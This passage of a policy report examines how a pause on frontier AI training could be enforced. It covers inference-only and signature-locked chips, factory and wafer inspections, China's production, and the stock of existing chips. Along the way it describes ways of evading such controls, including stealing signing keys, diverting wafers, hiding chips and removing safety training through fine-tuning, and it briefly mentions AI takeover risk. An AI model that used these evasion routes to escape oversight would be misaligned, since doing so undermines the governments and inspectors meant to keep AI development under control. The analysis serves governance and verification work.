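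A less drastic approach is to build the model's operations into the chip but leave the weights writable. Nearly all leading language models are transformers, which repeat the same few operations in every layer. A chip built only for those operations can use more of its area for arithmetic and less for the control circuits that make a processor flexible. In 2024 the American startup Etched announced such a chip, Sohu, and said a server with eight of them would produce more than 500,000 tokens per second running a 70-billion-weight Llama model. That figure is a total for all users, so it can't be compared with HC1's, and Etched published it before it had a chip on sale.

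Restricting a chip to transformers does little to prevent training, since developers train transformers too. Training includes working backwards through the model, which takes mostly the same multiplications as running it forwards. A designer could leave out parts that only training needs, such as the circuits that calculate corrections and the paths that carry them back through the layers. Buyers could not add these to a finished chip, but engineers can often make up for a missing function by combining others or by moving part of the work to the ordinary processor beside every AI chip.

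A chip can even train a model without running it backwards. In 2023 researchers at Princeton University fine-tuned models with up to 66 billion weights using only forward passes. They changed the weights slightly, ran the model to see whether its answers improved, and adjusted the weights accordingly. This method would be far too slow to train a frontier model from scratch. But it means any chip with writable weights can do some training, so a treaty could not rely on a fixed architecture alone.

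### Little writable memory and slow links

Groq's first chip had only 230 megabytes of memory, all of it on the chip, where the arithmetic units can reach it quickly. Running a large model therefore takes many chips. At one byte per weight, a trillion-weight model would fill about 4,350 of them. Training the same model takes 16 terabytes of memory, which would fill about 70,000.

That is a serious obstacle but not a prohibitive one, because a frontier training run already takes 145,000 H100s. Each Groq chip could perform up to 1.9 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second in 16-bit arithmetic. If 70,000 of them ran at 40% of that speed, which is generous for a chip designed for other work, they would complete the 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP run from the previous section in about three years. 700,000 chips would take under four months. A country that served its whole population with chips this small could well have that many.

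Cerebras takes the opposite approach and makes the largest chip in the world. According to the software developer Simon Willison (2024), its WSE-3 is 57 times the size of an H100 and has 44 gigabytes of on-chip memory. He reported speeds of 1,800 tokens per second with Llama 3.1 8B and 450 with the 70-billion-weight version. Cerebras also sells the chip for training. The company stores the weights in separate memory cabinets and sends them to the chip one layer at a time, so the 44 gigabytes doesn't limit the size of the model. This is another reason to combine a memory cap with slow external links.

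A limit on the speed of connections between chips is most secure if the chips are built without the circuits for faster links. Manufacturers often sell the same silicon at several prices and switch off some functions in the cheaper versions, sometimes only with software. In February 2021, Nvidia released a graphics card that ran at about half speed when mining the cryptocurrency Ethereum, but within weeks it accidentally published a software update that removed the limit. If the chips have no circuits for fast links, an owner would have to add new hardware to each one. For the sealed groups of 16 chips described in the previous section, the owner would have to open each housing, and a designer could make the chips stop working when that happens.

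Chips that run approved models need some writable memory to store conversations. Even with a trillion weights in permanent memory, a group of chips handling 50 long conversations would need about a terabyte of writable memory, enough to train a separate model with about 60 billion weights.

Google built an inference-only chip a decade ago. Peake notes in *AI Chip Architectures* that this first Tensor Processing Unit (TPU) ran neural networks 29 times as fast as an ordinary processor, with 80 times the energy efficiency. It had slow memory, worked with whole numbers and had no direct links to other TPUs, so it was practically useless for training. The second generation, announced in 2017, added decimal arithmetic, high-bandwidth memory and fast links, and later generations trained Google's Gemini models. Engineers can therefore build a useful chip that barely trains, but the same team can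 quickly add training in the next generation.

Companies now design inference chips for a market that also includes training chips. Nvidia agreed in December 2025 to license Groq's technology, in a deal reported at $20 billion, and its Groq 3 LPX racks were already in production by August, according to Tom's Hardware's *Hot Chips 2026* (2026). Nvidia describes LPX as an engine for generating tokens quickly, alongside Vera Rubin racks that handle training, long documents and large numbers of users. AMD is similarly combining Cerebras chips with its own Helios racks, which can also train frontier models.

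OpenAI's first chip, Jalapeño, comes closer to running a model entirely by itself. The research firm SemiAnalysis measured it running DeepSeek R1 at more than 700 tokens per second for a single user, and found that it produced more tokens per unit of power than Nvidia's Blackwell chips in almost every test. In October, Roach (2026) reported in *OpenAI’s Jalapeño ASICs are deployed alongside AMD EPYC ‘Turin’ CPUs as hosts* that the chip is already in use, with ordinary AMD processors managing the work.

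As a joke, OpenAI also showed SemiAnalysis the chip running the 1993 video game Doom, which OpenAI's coding tool Codex had adapted from written instructions. The demonstration shows that Jalapeño can run programs very different from the ones it was built for. It also shows that a shortage of training software no longer does much to stop people from training models on a chip, since AI can now write software for an unfamiliar one.

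| Chip | Model tested | Tokens per second for one user | Could it train a frontier model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taalas HC1 | Llama 3.1 8B | 17,000 | No, the weights are fixed |
| Cerebras WSE-3 | Llama 3.1 8B | 1,800 to 2,000 | Yes, Cerebras sells it for training |
| Groq, first generation | Llama 3.1 8B | 600 | Only in very large numbers |
| OpenAI Jalapeño | DeepSeek R1 (671B) | over 700 | Probably, since it is programmable |

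### Chips that run only signed models

A general-purpose chip could also check each model before running it. The body that approves models would calculate a fingerprint of the weights, a short number that changes completely if anyone alters a single weight, and sign it with a secret key. Each chip would contain the matching public key, which can verify signatures but can't produce them. When an operator loaded a model, the chip would recalculate the fingerprint and run the model only if the signature was valid for that fingerprint. The chip would have to check programs in the same way, because an operator who could run any program could use one that treats any data as weights.

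Checking that a model is approved would barely slow the chip. The chip does this only when loading the model, and checking a one-terabyte model at 10 gigabytes per second takes under two minutes. The same chip could also run any approved model, including future ones, so operators wouldn't need new hardware for each one.

The lock's signature check would work wherever the chip went, even if someone resold or smuggled it. By contrast, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that US export controls assume officials can check how buyers use chips after a sale and stop them from combining weaker chips, but the controls give officials no way to do either.

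The weakness of a locked chip is that its hardware can still train models. A government that owned the chips could study them for years in good laboratories, and a thief or dishonest official could take the secret key. In late 2010, hackers showed how to work out the keys that Sony used to sign PlayStation 3 software, using a mistake in how Sony produced its signatures. Sony could not fully repair the consoles it had already sold. If a country had a million locked chips as fast as H100s and found a similar flaw, it could complete the 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP run in about two weeks, possibly before other countries found out.

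A signature check therefore makes more sense in addition to a physical limit than in place of one. If the chips also had slow external links and limited memory, someone who bypassed the check would still have poor training hardware.

### Approving, repairing and withdrawing models

With signed models, whoever holds the secret key decides what the chips can run. If the United States and China each had to sign, neither could approve a dangerous model alone, but either could block an urgent repair. The system could instead require signatures from any three of five authorities. A thief would then need three keys, and no single government could stop an approval, though an outvoted government might leave the agreement. With hard-wired chips, approval would take place at the factory, where inspectors would compare the two layers that hold the weights with the approved model before production started.

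The approving body should test the version that will run on the chip. Compression like HC1's changes how a model behaves, so a model that passed its safety tests at full precision might not pass them at 3 bits.

It would also have to limit how capable an approved model may be, and setting that limit at the level of the leading models of the day would not necessarily be safe. *AI breakout time*, a post on LessWrong, argues that each new model speeds up the development of the next, so going from 80% to 100% of a dangerous level of capability takes less time than going from 60% to 80%. By this argument, a higher limit would leave other countries less time to respond to a violation. But if the limit were set below the leading models, people would lose models they already use, which would make the pause harder to accept.

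Chips might need a fresh signature every 90 days to keep running a model, which the authorities could refuse if the model turned out to be unsafe. But then a country's AI services would stop if the approving body collapsed or foreign governments withheld their signatures. China is already wary of this kind of dependence. In July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in the H20, and Nvidia replied that its chips had no "kill switches". Governments might more readily accept signatures that never expired, but they would have to trust each other to stop using any model that the authorities had withdrawn.

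Nobody can withdraw a hard-wired model remotely. Operators could put a separate filter in front of it to block dangerous requests, or they could replace the chips, which would take at least two months for the new design, plus manufacturing time. Outdated knowledge is easier to deal with, because an operator can give the model recent documents along with each question.

Small corrections need some way to change the model's behavior, and HC1's add-on weights provide one. They use a method called low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights alone and adds a small correction to their output. If W is a grid of fixed weights and x is its input, the layer calculates:

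- output = Wx + B(Ax)

A and B are two narrow grids that can be changed. If W is 4,096 by 4,096, it has 16.8 million weights. If A and B each have a width of 16, they have 131,072 weights in total, or 0.8% as many.

A company could use add-on weights to teach a model its own vocabulary or correct a persistent error. But *We need a hardware moratorium now* says that fine-tuning can also remove a model's safety training at negligible cost, and that this worked on every fine-tunable model tested, including ones from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Small changes to a model may also be enough to improve its abilities. The company Thinking Machines Lab reported in 2025 that, in its reinforcement learning experiments, LoRA worked as well as changing all the weights, even with very narrow grids of add-on weights.

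If anyone could load add-on weights freely, they could change the model's behavior even though the weights wired into the chip were fixed. A treaty could ban add-on weights, or require a signature for each set and limit the memory available for them. The Princeton method could calculate them slowly on the hard-wired chip, using only forward passes, but it has to try thousands of slightly different sets, so requiring a signature for each would block it. Working backwards through the full model is much more efficient but needs training-capable chips, so governments might license a few monitored facilities to keep some for calculating add-on weights. Most businesses could do without add-on weights and adapt a model through written instructions and examples, which don't change any weights.

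### Fast inference and AI research

Even a perfect inference-only chip could help someone build a better model elsewhere by speeding up AI research. If an AI agent writes 10 million tokens for a research project, that takes about 40 hours at 70 tokens per second and 10 minutes at 17,000. This speedup matters more as models do more of the research, and IFP found empirical support for rapid progress towards fully automating AI research. That research could produce better training methods, which would make a fixed limit on chips obsolete.

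How much faster the research would go depends on how much of it is writing and reasoning. Suppose these take 60% of a project's time and experiments take the rest. Making the writing and reasoning 100 times faster would make the project about 2.5 times as fast. If experiments took 90% of the time, it would be only 1.1 times as fast. Under a hard pause, researchers would have fewer and fewer chips for training experiments, so they would probably spend more of their time waiting to run them. The benefit would be greatest for ideas that researchers can test on small models or work out on paper.

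Fast chips can also produce large amounts of training data. At 17,000 tokens per second, one HC1 generates about 1.5 billion tokens a day, and 700 of them could generate a trillion a day. Lifland and colleagues note that Chinese companies distill American models, meaning they train their own models on the American models' answers. Distilling an approved model would mostly help a developer that was behind catch up to it. To surpass that model, the developer would need a way to pick out the best answers, as in reinforcement learning, and chips that can train a model on them.

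The chip cannot distinguish a customer's request from a researcher's, so any remedy has to come from outside the chip. Besides screening requests, *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* suggests logging and reviewing the data that developers train on. The inspectors that AI Frontiers would place inside companies could limit the use of autonomous agents and the companies' internal use of their models. Approving only models that are bad at AI research would be simpler to enforce, but much of that research is programming, which is one of the main things customers pay for. A hard pause that allowed today's best programming models would therefore need either some monitoring of how people used them or an initial limit on chips strict enough to compensate for faster research.

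### Testing a sample chip

Inspectors would have to pick the samples themselves, at random, because a manufacturer could otherwise give them specially prepared chips. If a fraction f of the chips in a shipment break the rules, a random sample of n chips includes at least one violator with probability 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ. If 1% of the chips break the rules, inspectors who sample 300 would catch at least one about 95% of the time, as long as their tests can recognize it. Factory inspections would cover the rest of the production line, and *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) considers such inspections feasible.

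To check a hard-wired chip, inspectors would first run several thousand secret inputs through it and compare the outputs with those of a reference copy of the approved model, which should match bit for bit. They would detect a different model immediately, but might miss an altered weight that affects only rare inputs, so they would also take some chips apart and photograph the two layers that hold the weights.

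They would then measure how much data the chip can store and change, including the space for conversations and add-on weights, and compare the total with the declared figure. To test the links, they would send data through every external connection at once, including maintenance connections, and record the highest total rate. X-ray images of the package could reveal memory or connections that the designer had not declared. For sealed groups, inspectors would open a few housings to check that the chips stop working.

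To test a chip's signature check, inspectors would try to load an approved model with one weight changed, a model with an expired signature, and an unsigned program. The chip should refuse all three. These tests would show only that the check works as intended, not that it can withstand an attack, so independent security laboratories would also need the full design and a year or more to try to break it. They would have to do this before factories made the chip in large numbers, because any flaw found later would already be in every chip sold.

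The last test would be the training trial described in the previous section. If a chip has a lock, engineers should run the trial with the lock switched off, to measure how much training capacity a country would gain if it broke the lock.

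## Stopping production and checking that it has stopped

Inspectors can test a sample chip to learn what it can do, but the test won't show whether the factory also makes other kinds. To find that out, they would have to follow production through several industries, each with only a few large companies.

### From lithography machine to server

Lithography machines print an advanced chip's circuits one layer at a time onto a wafer, a disc of silicon 30 centimeters across. ASML builds about 60 extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines a year and sells them for $200 million to $400 million each. The Netherlands requires export licenses for them and has never let ASML ship one to China, so it could end foreign sales by refusing every license. A sale would be hard to hide, because each machine weighs about 180 tonnes and needs ASML's engineers to install and maintain it. But ending sales would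 only prevent new capacity, and chipmakers already own a few hundred of the machines.

Most of those machines are at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures chips for Nvidia, AMD and others. Epoch AI estimates that TSMC has about 90% of the world's advanced fabrication. Samsung and Intel have most of the rest. TrendForce's *TSMC 3nm Monthly Wafer Starts to Hit 180K by Early 4Q26* (2026) cites press reports that TSMC could start 180,000 wafers a month on its 3-nanometer process by early in the fourth quarter of 2026, and more than 260,000 counting its newer 2-nanometer process. A government would order a halt at this stage by telling the factory which designs it may no longer make.

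SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make almost all high-bandwidth memory. SK Hynix had more than half of the market in 2025. Epoch AI found that memory made up 63% of the component cost of AI chips by the end of that year.

Packaging joins the memory to the logic die, the piece of silicon that does the arithmetic. In TSMC's method, CoWoS, both sit on a thin layer of silicon that contains only wiring. TrendForce's *TSMC CoWoS Supply-Demand Gap Reportedly Seen Narrowing from 20% to 10%* (2026) puts TSMC's capacity at 120,000 to 140,000 wafers a month in 2026, and the whole industry's at nearly 200,000. The Taiwanese companies Foxconn, Quanta and Wistron then build many of the finished chips into servers.

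Companies have quickly stopped making particular chips before. In August 2025, Nvidia told suppliers to stop making the H20, several weeks after Chinese authorities told Tencent, ByteDance and others not to buy it, Davies (2025) reported. According to Engadget's *NVIDIA reportedly stops production of H20 AI chips*, the suppliers were Amkor, which packaged the chip, Samsung, which supplied its memory, and Foxconn, which did the final processing. One designer's instructions were enough to stop work at three other companies. But Nvidia had lost its customers for the chip and had no reason to keep making it in secret.

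US restrictions did not stop Huawei from getting advanced chips. In 2020 the US government barred factories that used American technology from making Huawei's designs without a license, and TSMC stopped supplying the company that September. Three years later Huawei released a phone with an advanced processor made by SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer. Huawei also got chips made by TSMC. In 2024 TSMC cut off another Chinese company, Sophgo, after a die it had made for Sophgo turned up in a Huawei AI processor. Later estimates put the number of such dies at more than two million. TSMC had the designs and the wafers in its own factories, but it didn't know who the real customer was. A treaty that banned designs rather than customers would be less vulnerable to front companies, because a training-capable chip would be illegal whoever ordered it.

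### Why a total ban would be easier to check

If governments banned all advanced chips, the factories would close, and satellite images and electricity records would show whether they stayed closed. The ban would also end the supply of new processors for phones and computers, so few governments would consider it.

A ban on all AI chips would leave most advanced logic production running. Epoch AI found that the four largest AI chip designers used over 90% of the world's CoWoS packaging and high-bandwidth memory in 2025, but only about 12% of its advanced logic. Most of these memory and packaging lines could therefore close, and inspectors would only need to check that they stayed idle. *If Anyone Builds It* argues that inspectors could make sure the wafer factories still running made no specialized AI chips. Inspectors could often tell the chips apart by size, since a phone processor measures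 roughly 100 square millimeters and an H100 measures 814.

The hard pause is more difficult to check, because factories would keep making AI chips. The hard-wired HC1 from the previous section measures 815 square millimeters, so inspectors couldn't distinguish it from an H100 by size. Permitted and banned products could also share a factory. Samsung has orders to make Nvidia's Groq 3 inference chip and makes the bottom layer of the newest high-bandwidth memory, according to Zeng (2026). Inspectors couldn't tell from a busy production line whether the company was complying.

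Governments could make inspection easier by permitting only chips that use neither high-bandwidth memory nor CoWoS. HC1 and Groq's first chip use neither, so the production lines for both could close, as they would under a ban on all AI chips. But chips without high-bandwidth memory handle long conversations less well. Cerebras's training chip doesn't use this memory either, so inspectors would still have to check the chips' logic.

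### What inspectors would count

The best place to start is the masks, the patterned plates that lithography machines use to print each layer. A factory needs several dozen to print an advanced chip. Inspectors would hold a fingerprint of every approved design file, compare each new mask with the file, and lock the masks away when not in use. They would have to check every mask rather than a sample, because changing a few wiring layers could connect fast links that the approved design leaves disconnected. Chip designs are valuable secrets, so companies would object to showing them to inspectors from rival countries. A sealed machine that reported only whether a mask matched would address much of that objection.

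Inspectors would then count wafers. Factories already track each one through hundreds of steps, usually in carriers of 25. The number started should equal the total of those finished, in progress and scrapped. A factory could hide banned chips by reporting good wafers as scrap, so inspectors would need to take custody of scrapped wafers and watch them being destroyed.

A factory could also cheat by under-reporting its yield, the share of chips on a wafer that work. If a line started 50,000 wafers a month with 60 chips on each, and reported a yield of 60% when the true figure was 65%, it would have 150,000 undeclared chips a month. These would be copies of the approved design, so they would break a national quota on inference-only chips but would not add any chips built for training.

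Memory makers would give each stack of high-bandwidth memory a serial number, and inspectors would match the stacks to finished chips, such as the H100, which uses five. If a stack left the factory but wasn't in an approved chip, a declared warehouse or the scrap, inspectors would ask where it was.

Epoch AI already does a rough version of this accounting from outside. It estimates the supply of wafers, packaging and memory from revenues and reported capacity, then compares each with what the AI chips sold must have used. It puts the number of advanced wafers available for 2025's chips at 3.2 to 3.5 million, an uncertainty of 300,000 wafers. Inspectors would need the factories' own records to make a much more precise estimate.

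Random sampling of finished chips would catch a manufacturer that mixed banned chips into declared shipments. It would miss chips that never entered a declared shipment, which is why the wafer and memory counts matter.

*How to Catch a GPU* compares eight plans for international AI agreements. Six include tracking chip production, but only three include inspecting the factories and only two include capping production.

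### How small a diversion would matter

The example training run from earlier takes 145,000 H100s. About 60 chips of that size fit on a wafer, and if 60% of them work:

- 145,000 chips ÷ (60 × 0.6 working chips per wafer) ≈ 4,000 wafers

TSMC starts 260,000 wafers a month on its two newest processes, so the diverted wafers would equal about 11 hours of starts. Spread over a year, they would be about one wafer in 775. The real number could be smaller, because the H100 uses an older process and newer ones fit more computing power on each wafer.

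Packaging the same chips would take about 4,800 CoWoS wafers, at roughly 30 chips per wafer. That is 2.4% of the industry's current monthly capacity. If the permitted chips didn't need CoWoS and legal CoWoS production fell by 90%, those 4,800 wafers would be about a quarter of a month's output and much easier to notice.

The run would also need fewer diverted wafers as training methods improved. If methods kept improving threefold a year, after three years it would take about 5,400 H100s, or 150 wafers, which fit in six carriers. Counting alone is unlikely to find so few, given the ordinary errors in a large factory's records. A secret design needs a full set of masks however many wafers the factory prints, so mask control would become more important as the pause went on.

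Chips already in production would need their own rule. Epoch AI estimates that factories make the logic roughly 16 weeks before the finished chip ships. The four largest designers used about 400,000 wafers' worth of logic for their 2025 chips, so at any time about 120,000 wafers' worth would have been made but not yet shipped. That is enough for more than four million H100-sized chips, about 30 times as many as the example run needs. A treaty that let companies finish the work they had started would add all of these chips to the installed stock. Destroying them would be safer but would cost the companies a great deal. Companies would also have a strong incentive to speed up production before the halt began.

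TrendForce's *AI Competition Turns into a Supply Chain Arms Race* (2026) describes shortages of CoWoS, packaging equipment, substrates and materials. These shortages make a secret packaging line hard to supply today, but a fall in legal production would leave much of the equipment unused and its operators looking for work. Inspectors would have to seal or dismantle the machines, or at least keep track of them.

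### How much warning governments would have

A proposal posted online in September 2026 bases its limits on AI on how long governments would need to respond. It borrows from the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, which aimed to keep the country at least a year away from having a bomb. The proposal would set the limits so that a skilled team with ample resources would need two to three years to get from permitted models to gravely dangerous ones. The author counts a model as dangerous if it could fully automate its own improvement or help someone carry out a biological attack on people.

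The author chose a breakout time of two to three years so that the true figure would be at least one year even if the estimate was badly wrong. Governments could lengthen it by allowing only weaker models or fewer chips, and would tighten these limits if someone published a better training method. The author believes that fully automated self-improvement is one to two years away at the current pace, and so suggests destroying the weights of at least GPT-6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable 5.1. These figures are the author's own judgments, and the proposal gives no method for measuring breakout time.

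The idea can still show how accurate factory inspections must be. For the example run alone to take at least two years, a violator could have no more than about 20,000 undetected H100s, or 550 wafers' worth. For three years, the limit would be about 370 wafers. These limits are totals for the whole pause, and they assume the violator has no hidden chips from before the halt.

*How to Catch a GPU* divides enforcement into three tasks: preventing violations at monitored sites, ensuring that new chips go only to monitored sites, and finding hidden chips. According to the paper, governments could probably keep control of new chips today, by halting production if necessary, because so few companies make the essential parts. The paper also describes a covert factory for frontier AI chips as infeasible at present. That will become less true as training needs fewer or simpler chips, but a chip factory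 should remain easier to find than the small data centers that would then matter.

Finding hidden chips is the weakest part of verification. Satellites can reliably detect data centers above about 10 megawatts, or 10,000 H100s, mainly from their cooling equipment. In one test, software found every site above that size in the available images and missed every smaller one. The cooling equipment for 1,000 H100s looks like a hospital's or a supermarket's, and 100 H100s fit in a 12-meter container. The paper cannot rule out that clusters of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s could escape detection if their owners actively hid them. It reports that Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to their owners, and estimates that about a million would remain unaccounted for after further work.

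A million chips is about seven times the number needed for the example run, so early in a pause, hidden chips from before the halt would probably be a greater danger than a small factory leak. Stopping production would at least keep that hidden supply from growing. The paper notes that if all new chips are under control, the search for hidden ones only has to succeed once, when the agreement starts. It doesn't cover how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement, which matters because China has its own chip factories.

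### China's own production

China can make AI chips without ASML's most advanced machines or TSMC. Its chipmaker SMIC uses older lithography machines and prints the finest layers in several passes. PauseAI described SMIC's 7-nanometer AI chips as about three years behind the best available process, with low yields. Huawei designs the leading Chinese AI chips, the Ascend series.

Beijing has been encouraging companies to use domestic chips. Brookings' *Ball game's over* (2026) reports that the US government approved sales of Nvidia's H200 to ten Chinese companies, but none had bought any by mid-May 2026 because Chinese authorities objected. Semafor's *Nvidia stops making China-bound AI chips* (2026) reported that Nvidia had stopped making chips for China by March. According to Brookings, DeepSeek optimized its V4 model for Ascend chips, and Huawei plans to stack circuits so that SMIC can make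 faster chips without extreme-ultraviolet machines. Huawei says this could match the performance of TSMC's 1.4-nanometer process by 2031. TSMC expects to mass-produce chips with that process in 2028, so even on Huawei's schedule China would still be some years behind.

Memory limits China's production of AI chips more than logic does. CXMT, China's main maker of high-bandwidth memory, started years after its Korean rivals. Analysts in 2025 expected it to make about 2 million stacks in 2026. Huawei's Ascend 910C uses eight stacks, so that would be enough for 250,000 chips. Each chip has about 80% of an H100's arithmetic speed, so together they would equal about 200,000 H100s, more than the example training run takes. SMIC could make the logic for all of them with roughly 16,000 wafers, even if only 40% of the dies worked, and its advanced lines probably process more than that in a month. Huawei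 has also announced its own high-bandwidth memory.

Peak speed overstates how useful these chips are for training. SemiAnalysis reported that using Huawei chips had delayed the training of a DeepSeek model, and that DeepSeek still served most of its tokens on Western hardware. Asia Times reported that Chinese commentators who welcomed the H200 expected companies to train models on it and use domestic chips for inference. The Ascend chips still count as training-capable under the hard pause, because enough of them could train a frontier model.

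A halt enforced only through the Netherlands, Taiwan, South Korea and the United States would therefore fail, because it would stop most of the world's production but leave China as the main supplier of new training chips. Foreign suppliers could still slow the growth of China's chip production. SMIC relies on foreign lithography machines, which need spare parts and service, and China has no working replacement for the most advanced ones. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a laboratory in Shenzhen had built a prototype extreme-ultraviolet machine but had not yet made working chips with it. The government's target for working chips was 2028.

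If China joined the agreement, inspectors could use the same methods at SMIC and CXMT as at TSMC and SK Hynix. The factories are large and their locations are known. SMIC's low yields would make counting harder, though, because a factory that legitimately discards more than half of its dies could more easily hide good ones among them. Inspectors would have to test a sample of the discarded dies too.

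### Signs that the halt is failing

The factories' records would provide some of the warning signs, such as memory stacks with no matching chip, an unexplained rise in scrap, a mask that matches no approved design, or the use of more electricity and chemicals than the declared output needs. Any one of these could have an innocent cause, since yields and scrap rates change whenever a factory adjusts its process. Several at once, or a refusal to let inspectors see the wafers, would be much more serious.

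Other warnings would come from the market. A training-capable chip with a manufacturing date after the halt would be close to proof of a violation, and anyone who obtained one could take it apart, as the Canadian firm TechInsights did when it found TSMC's die inside Huawei's processor. Training-capable chips should become scarcer as they fail or governments retire them, so if black-market prices fell while demand stayed strong, someone might be making more.

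Governments should also watch for preparations to restart production. A country might break no rule by building many more advanced factories than its permitted chips needed, but it could switch them to training chips later. Processing a wafer takes about three months, and the finished chip ships about four months later. If the example run then took 100 days, a country that expelled the inspectors would need about ten months to train the model on newly made chips, assuming it had the masks and memory ready. Ten months is well short of the two to three years the September proposal recommends. A total ban would give more warning, because a closed factory would have to rehire staff and get its machines working again, while a factory already making inference-only chips could change over with a new set of masks.

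## Dealing with the training chips already in use

A production halt would leave every existing chip working. Epoch AI has counted 20.2 million frontier AI chips. If each does about the work of one H100, they could support 139 copies of the example training run at once, at 145,000 chips each. They could instead support 13 runs ten times as large, which is closer to what the leading models of late 2026 may need.

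The stock has probably grown since *How to Catch a GPU* reported that count in July. Epoch AI estimated in January that the world's AI computing power was doubling about every seven months. At that rate, the total would now be above 30 million H100-equivalents.

Most of these chips belong to a few American companies. Epoch AI estimated that at the end of 2025 Google held about a quarter of the world's AI computing power, mostly in its own TPUs, while all Chinese companies together held about 5%. If the total stock is 20.2 million, Google would have enough for 34 example runs and the Chinese companies enough for almost seven. An Epoch AI survey of large AI clusters in early 2025 found that about 75% of their computing power was located in the United States and 15% in China, though it covered only part of the world's chips. Some companies train mostly on chips they don't own. OpenAI, for instance,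 largely uses chips that belong to Microsoft, Oracle and other cloud companies.

Nobody could start 139 frontier runs next week, because most of the chips are already serving customers or running experiments, and many are at sites too small or too poorly connected for a frontier run. But a government that wanted one run would need only 0.7% of the stock.

Estimates of how many chips could escape control differ about fiftyfold. David Krueger, a University of Montreal researcher who founded a nonprofit that warns the public about AI and co-authored the October report, says in *The midterms weren't really about data centers* (2026) that governments could locate and govern more than 99.9% of existing chips. The missing 0.1% would be about 20,000 chips, which would need two years to finish the example run. *How to Catch a GPU* estimates that a million chips would remain unaccounted for, enough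 to finish the run in about two weeks. The estimates may differ partly because they count different things, since a chip with no known owner today could still be easy to find once the law requires owners to report it. The danger also depends on who has the missing chips, because a thousand owners with 20 each are much less dangerous than one government with 20,000.

### How slowly chips wear out

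Chips do fail, and during a halt nobody could buy new ones of the same kind. If a constant fraction fails each year, the stock shrinks like this:

- S(t) = S₀ × e^(−λt)

S₀ is the number of chips at the start, t is the time in years and λ is the yearly failure rate. Meta trained its Llama 3.1 model on 16,384 H100s in 2024 and reported that faulty chips and faulty high-bandwidth memory interrupted the run 220 times over 54 days. That is 1.3% of the chips in 54 days, or about 9% a year. The rate of permanent loss is probably lower because technicians can return some faulty chips to service, but chips may also fail more often as they age.

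| Yearly failure rate (λ) | Chips left after 5 years | Chips left after 10 years | Years until too few remain for one example run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 (most faults are repairable) | 18.3 million | 16.5 million | 247 |
| 0.09 (Meta's rate) | 12.9 million | 8.2 million | 55 |
| 0.33 (chips last three years on average) | 3.8 million | 0.7 million | 15 |

Even in the table's most pessimistic row, wear alone would take 15 years to make one example run impossible. A government that planned to cheat could make its chips last longer than the table shows by storing them switched off, so that they barely wear, and using some for spare parts.

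Retiring chips deliberately is much faster. If governments remove chips at a rate ρ on top of ordinary wear, the exponent becomes −(λ + ρ)t. Going from 20.2 million chips to 145,000 in three years requires λ + ρ to be about 1.65, which means removing 81% of the remaining chips each year. The October report's plan to phase out "most or all" of the existing stock is therefore essential to a ten-year pause. The speed of the phase-out would depend on how quickly factories could make inference-only replacements, unless countries accepted losing some AI services in the meantime.

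As Krueger points out, a government that wanted to keep training frontier models in secret after the phase-out would have to hide many old chips or make new ones. During the phase-out, it could keep using the chips it had not yet retired, so countries would need other limits for those years.

### Progress without new chips

Better algorithms offset wear by reducing the computation needed to train a given model. If training that model after t years takes A(t) times less computation than it does today, the stock's effective computing power is S(t) × A(t). If chips fail at Meta's rate, a threefold improvement in algorithms over one year makes up for twelve years of wear.

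Threefold is near the bottom of the earlier range of 3 to 60. Epoch AI studied language models from 2012 to 2023 and estimated that the computation needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months (a 2.8-fold fall per year), with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. All these figures come from years when researchers had more chips every year, so they are weak evidence about a period when the supply is fixed.

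A simple model can give a sense of the difference. Suppose progress depends equally on research labor, L, and on the computing power available for experiments, C, and gets harder as researchers use up the easy improvements:

- yearly growth rate of A = θ × √(L × C) ÷ A^β

θ is a constant, and β sets how quickly improvements get harder to find. Suppose that before the halt A and C both triple each year while L grows by half, which makes β about 0.68. If C then stops growing, A still improves about 2.4-fold in the first year, but only 1.4-fold in the tenth. Over the decade it improves about 110-fold, compared with 59,000-fold at the old rate. If L stops growing as well, the total is only 23-fold.

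After ten years, the example run would take about 1,300 H100s in the 110-fold case and 6,300 in the 23-fold case. If research continued at its old rate, it would take two or three. Inspectors would have a reasonable chance of finding a few thousand chips but almost none of finding three, so how much research slows is one of the most important unknowns in the design. The model's inputs are only illustrative, and it holds C steady, whereas a phase-out would reduce it.

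Researchers disagree about whether labor can make up for missing chips. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu studied this in 2025, using data from four leading AI companies. They found that labor and computing power were good substitutes under one set of assumptions, but could hardly replace each other once the analysis accounted for useful experiments getting larger as frontier models do. If the second result is right, a fixed stock of chips would slow research more than the model above suggests.

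The history of the transformer supports both views. Its inventors at Google trained the larger version of their 2017 model on eight chips in three and a half days, so no plausible limit on chips would have stopped them. But Hans Gundlach and colleagues at MIT found in 2025 that switching to transformers saves more computation in larger models. Researchers who could run only small experiments would have seen less reason to switch.

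AI agents could also supply the labor. In the model, if agents made labor (L) grow tenfold every year, progress would eventually be faster than before the halt. In practice, the agents would probably run short of chips for experiments, as human researchers do, and extra labor would then help less and less.

Larsen and Dean describe an illustrative company that uses 64% of its computing power to make models more capable. They roughly estimate that capping this share at 15% for AI companies from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, a period of very rapid AI progress driven by AI research, by a year. They think a year is most likely too short to prevent an AI takeover, and want governments to use it to set up something more durable. Their plan does not stop chip production, so combining it with a halt could gain more time. Still, their estimate suggests that even a deep cut in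 research computing may not gain much time.

Today's chips may already be enough to train dangerously capable AI if researchers find better methods. A production halt would then delay the danger without preventing it. *AI breakout time* favors controlling the chip supply chain, but accepts that an effective pause would also need controls and monitoring for existing chips.

### Registering chips and gathering them at monitored sites

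Registration is the least intrusive of these controls. Owners would report each chip's serial number, location and main users, and governments would compare the reports with manufacturers' sales records. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) examines checks that the United States could introduce in about a year to enforce its export controls. These would verify whether chips are still where they should be, whether the companies using them are legitimate, and whether anyone is using them for prohibited purposes. Because the Bureau of Industry and Security has limited resources, the paper favors methods in which private companies do much of the checking. According to the paper, these methods could also help monitor an international agreement.

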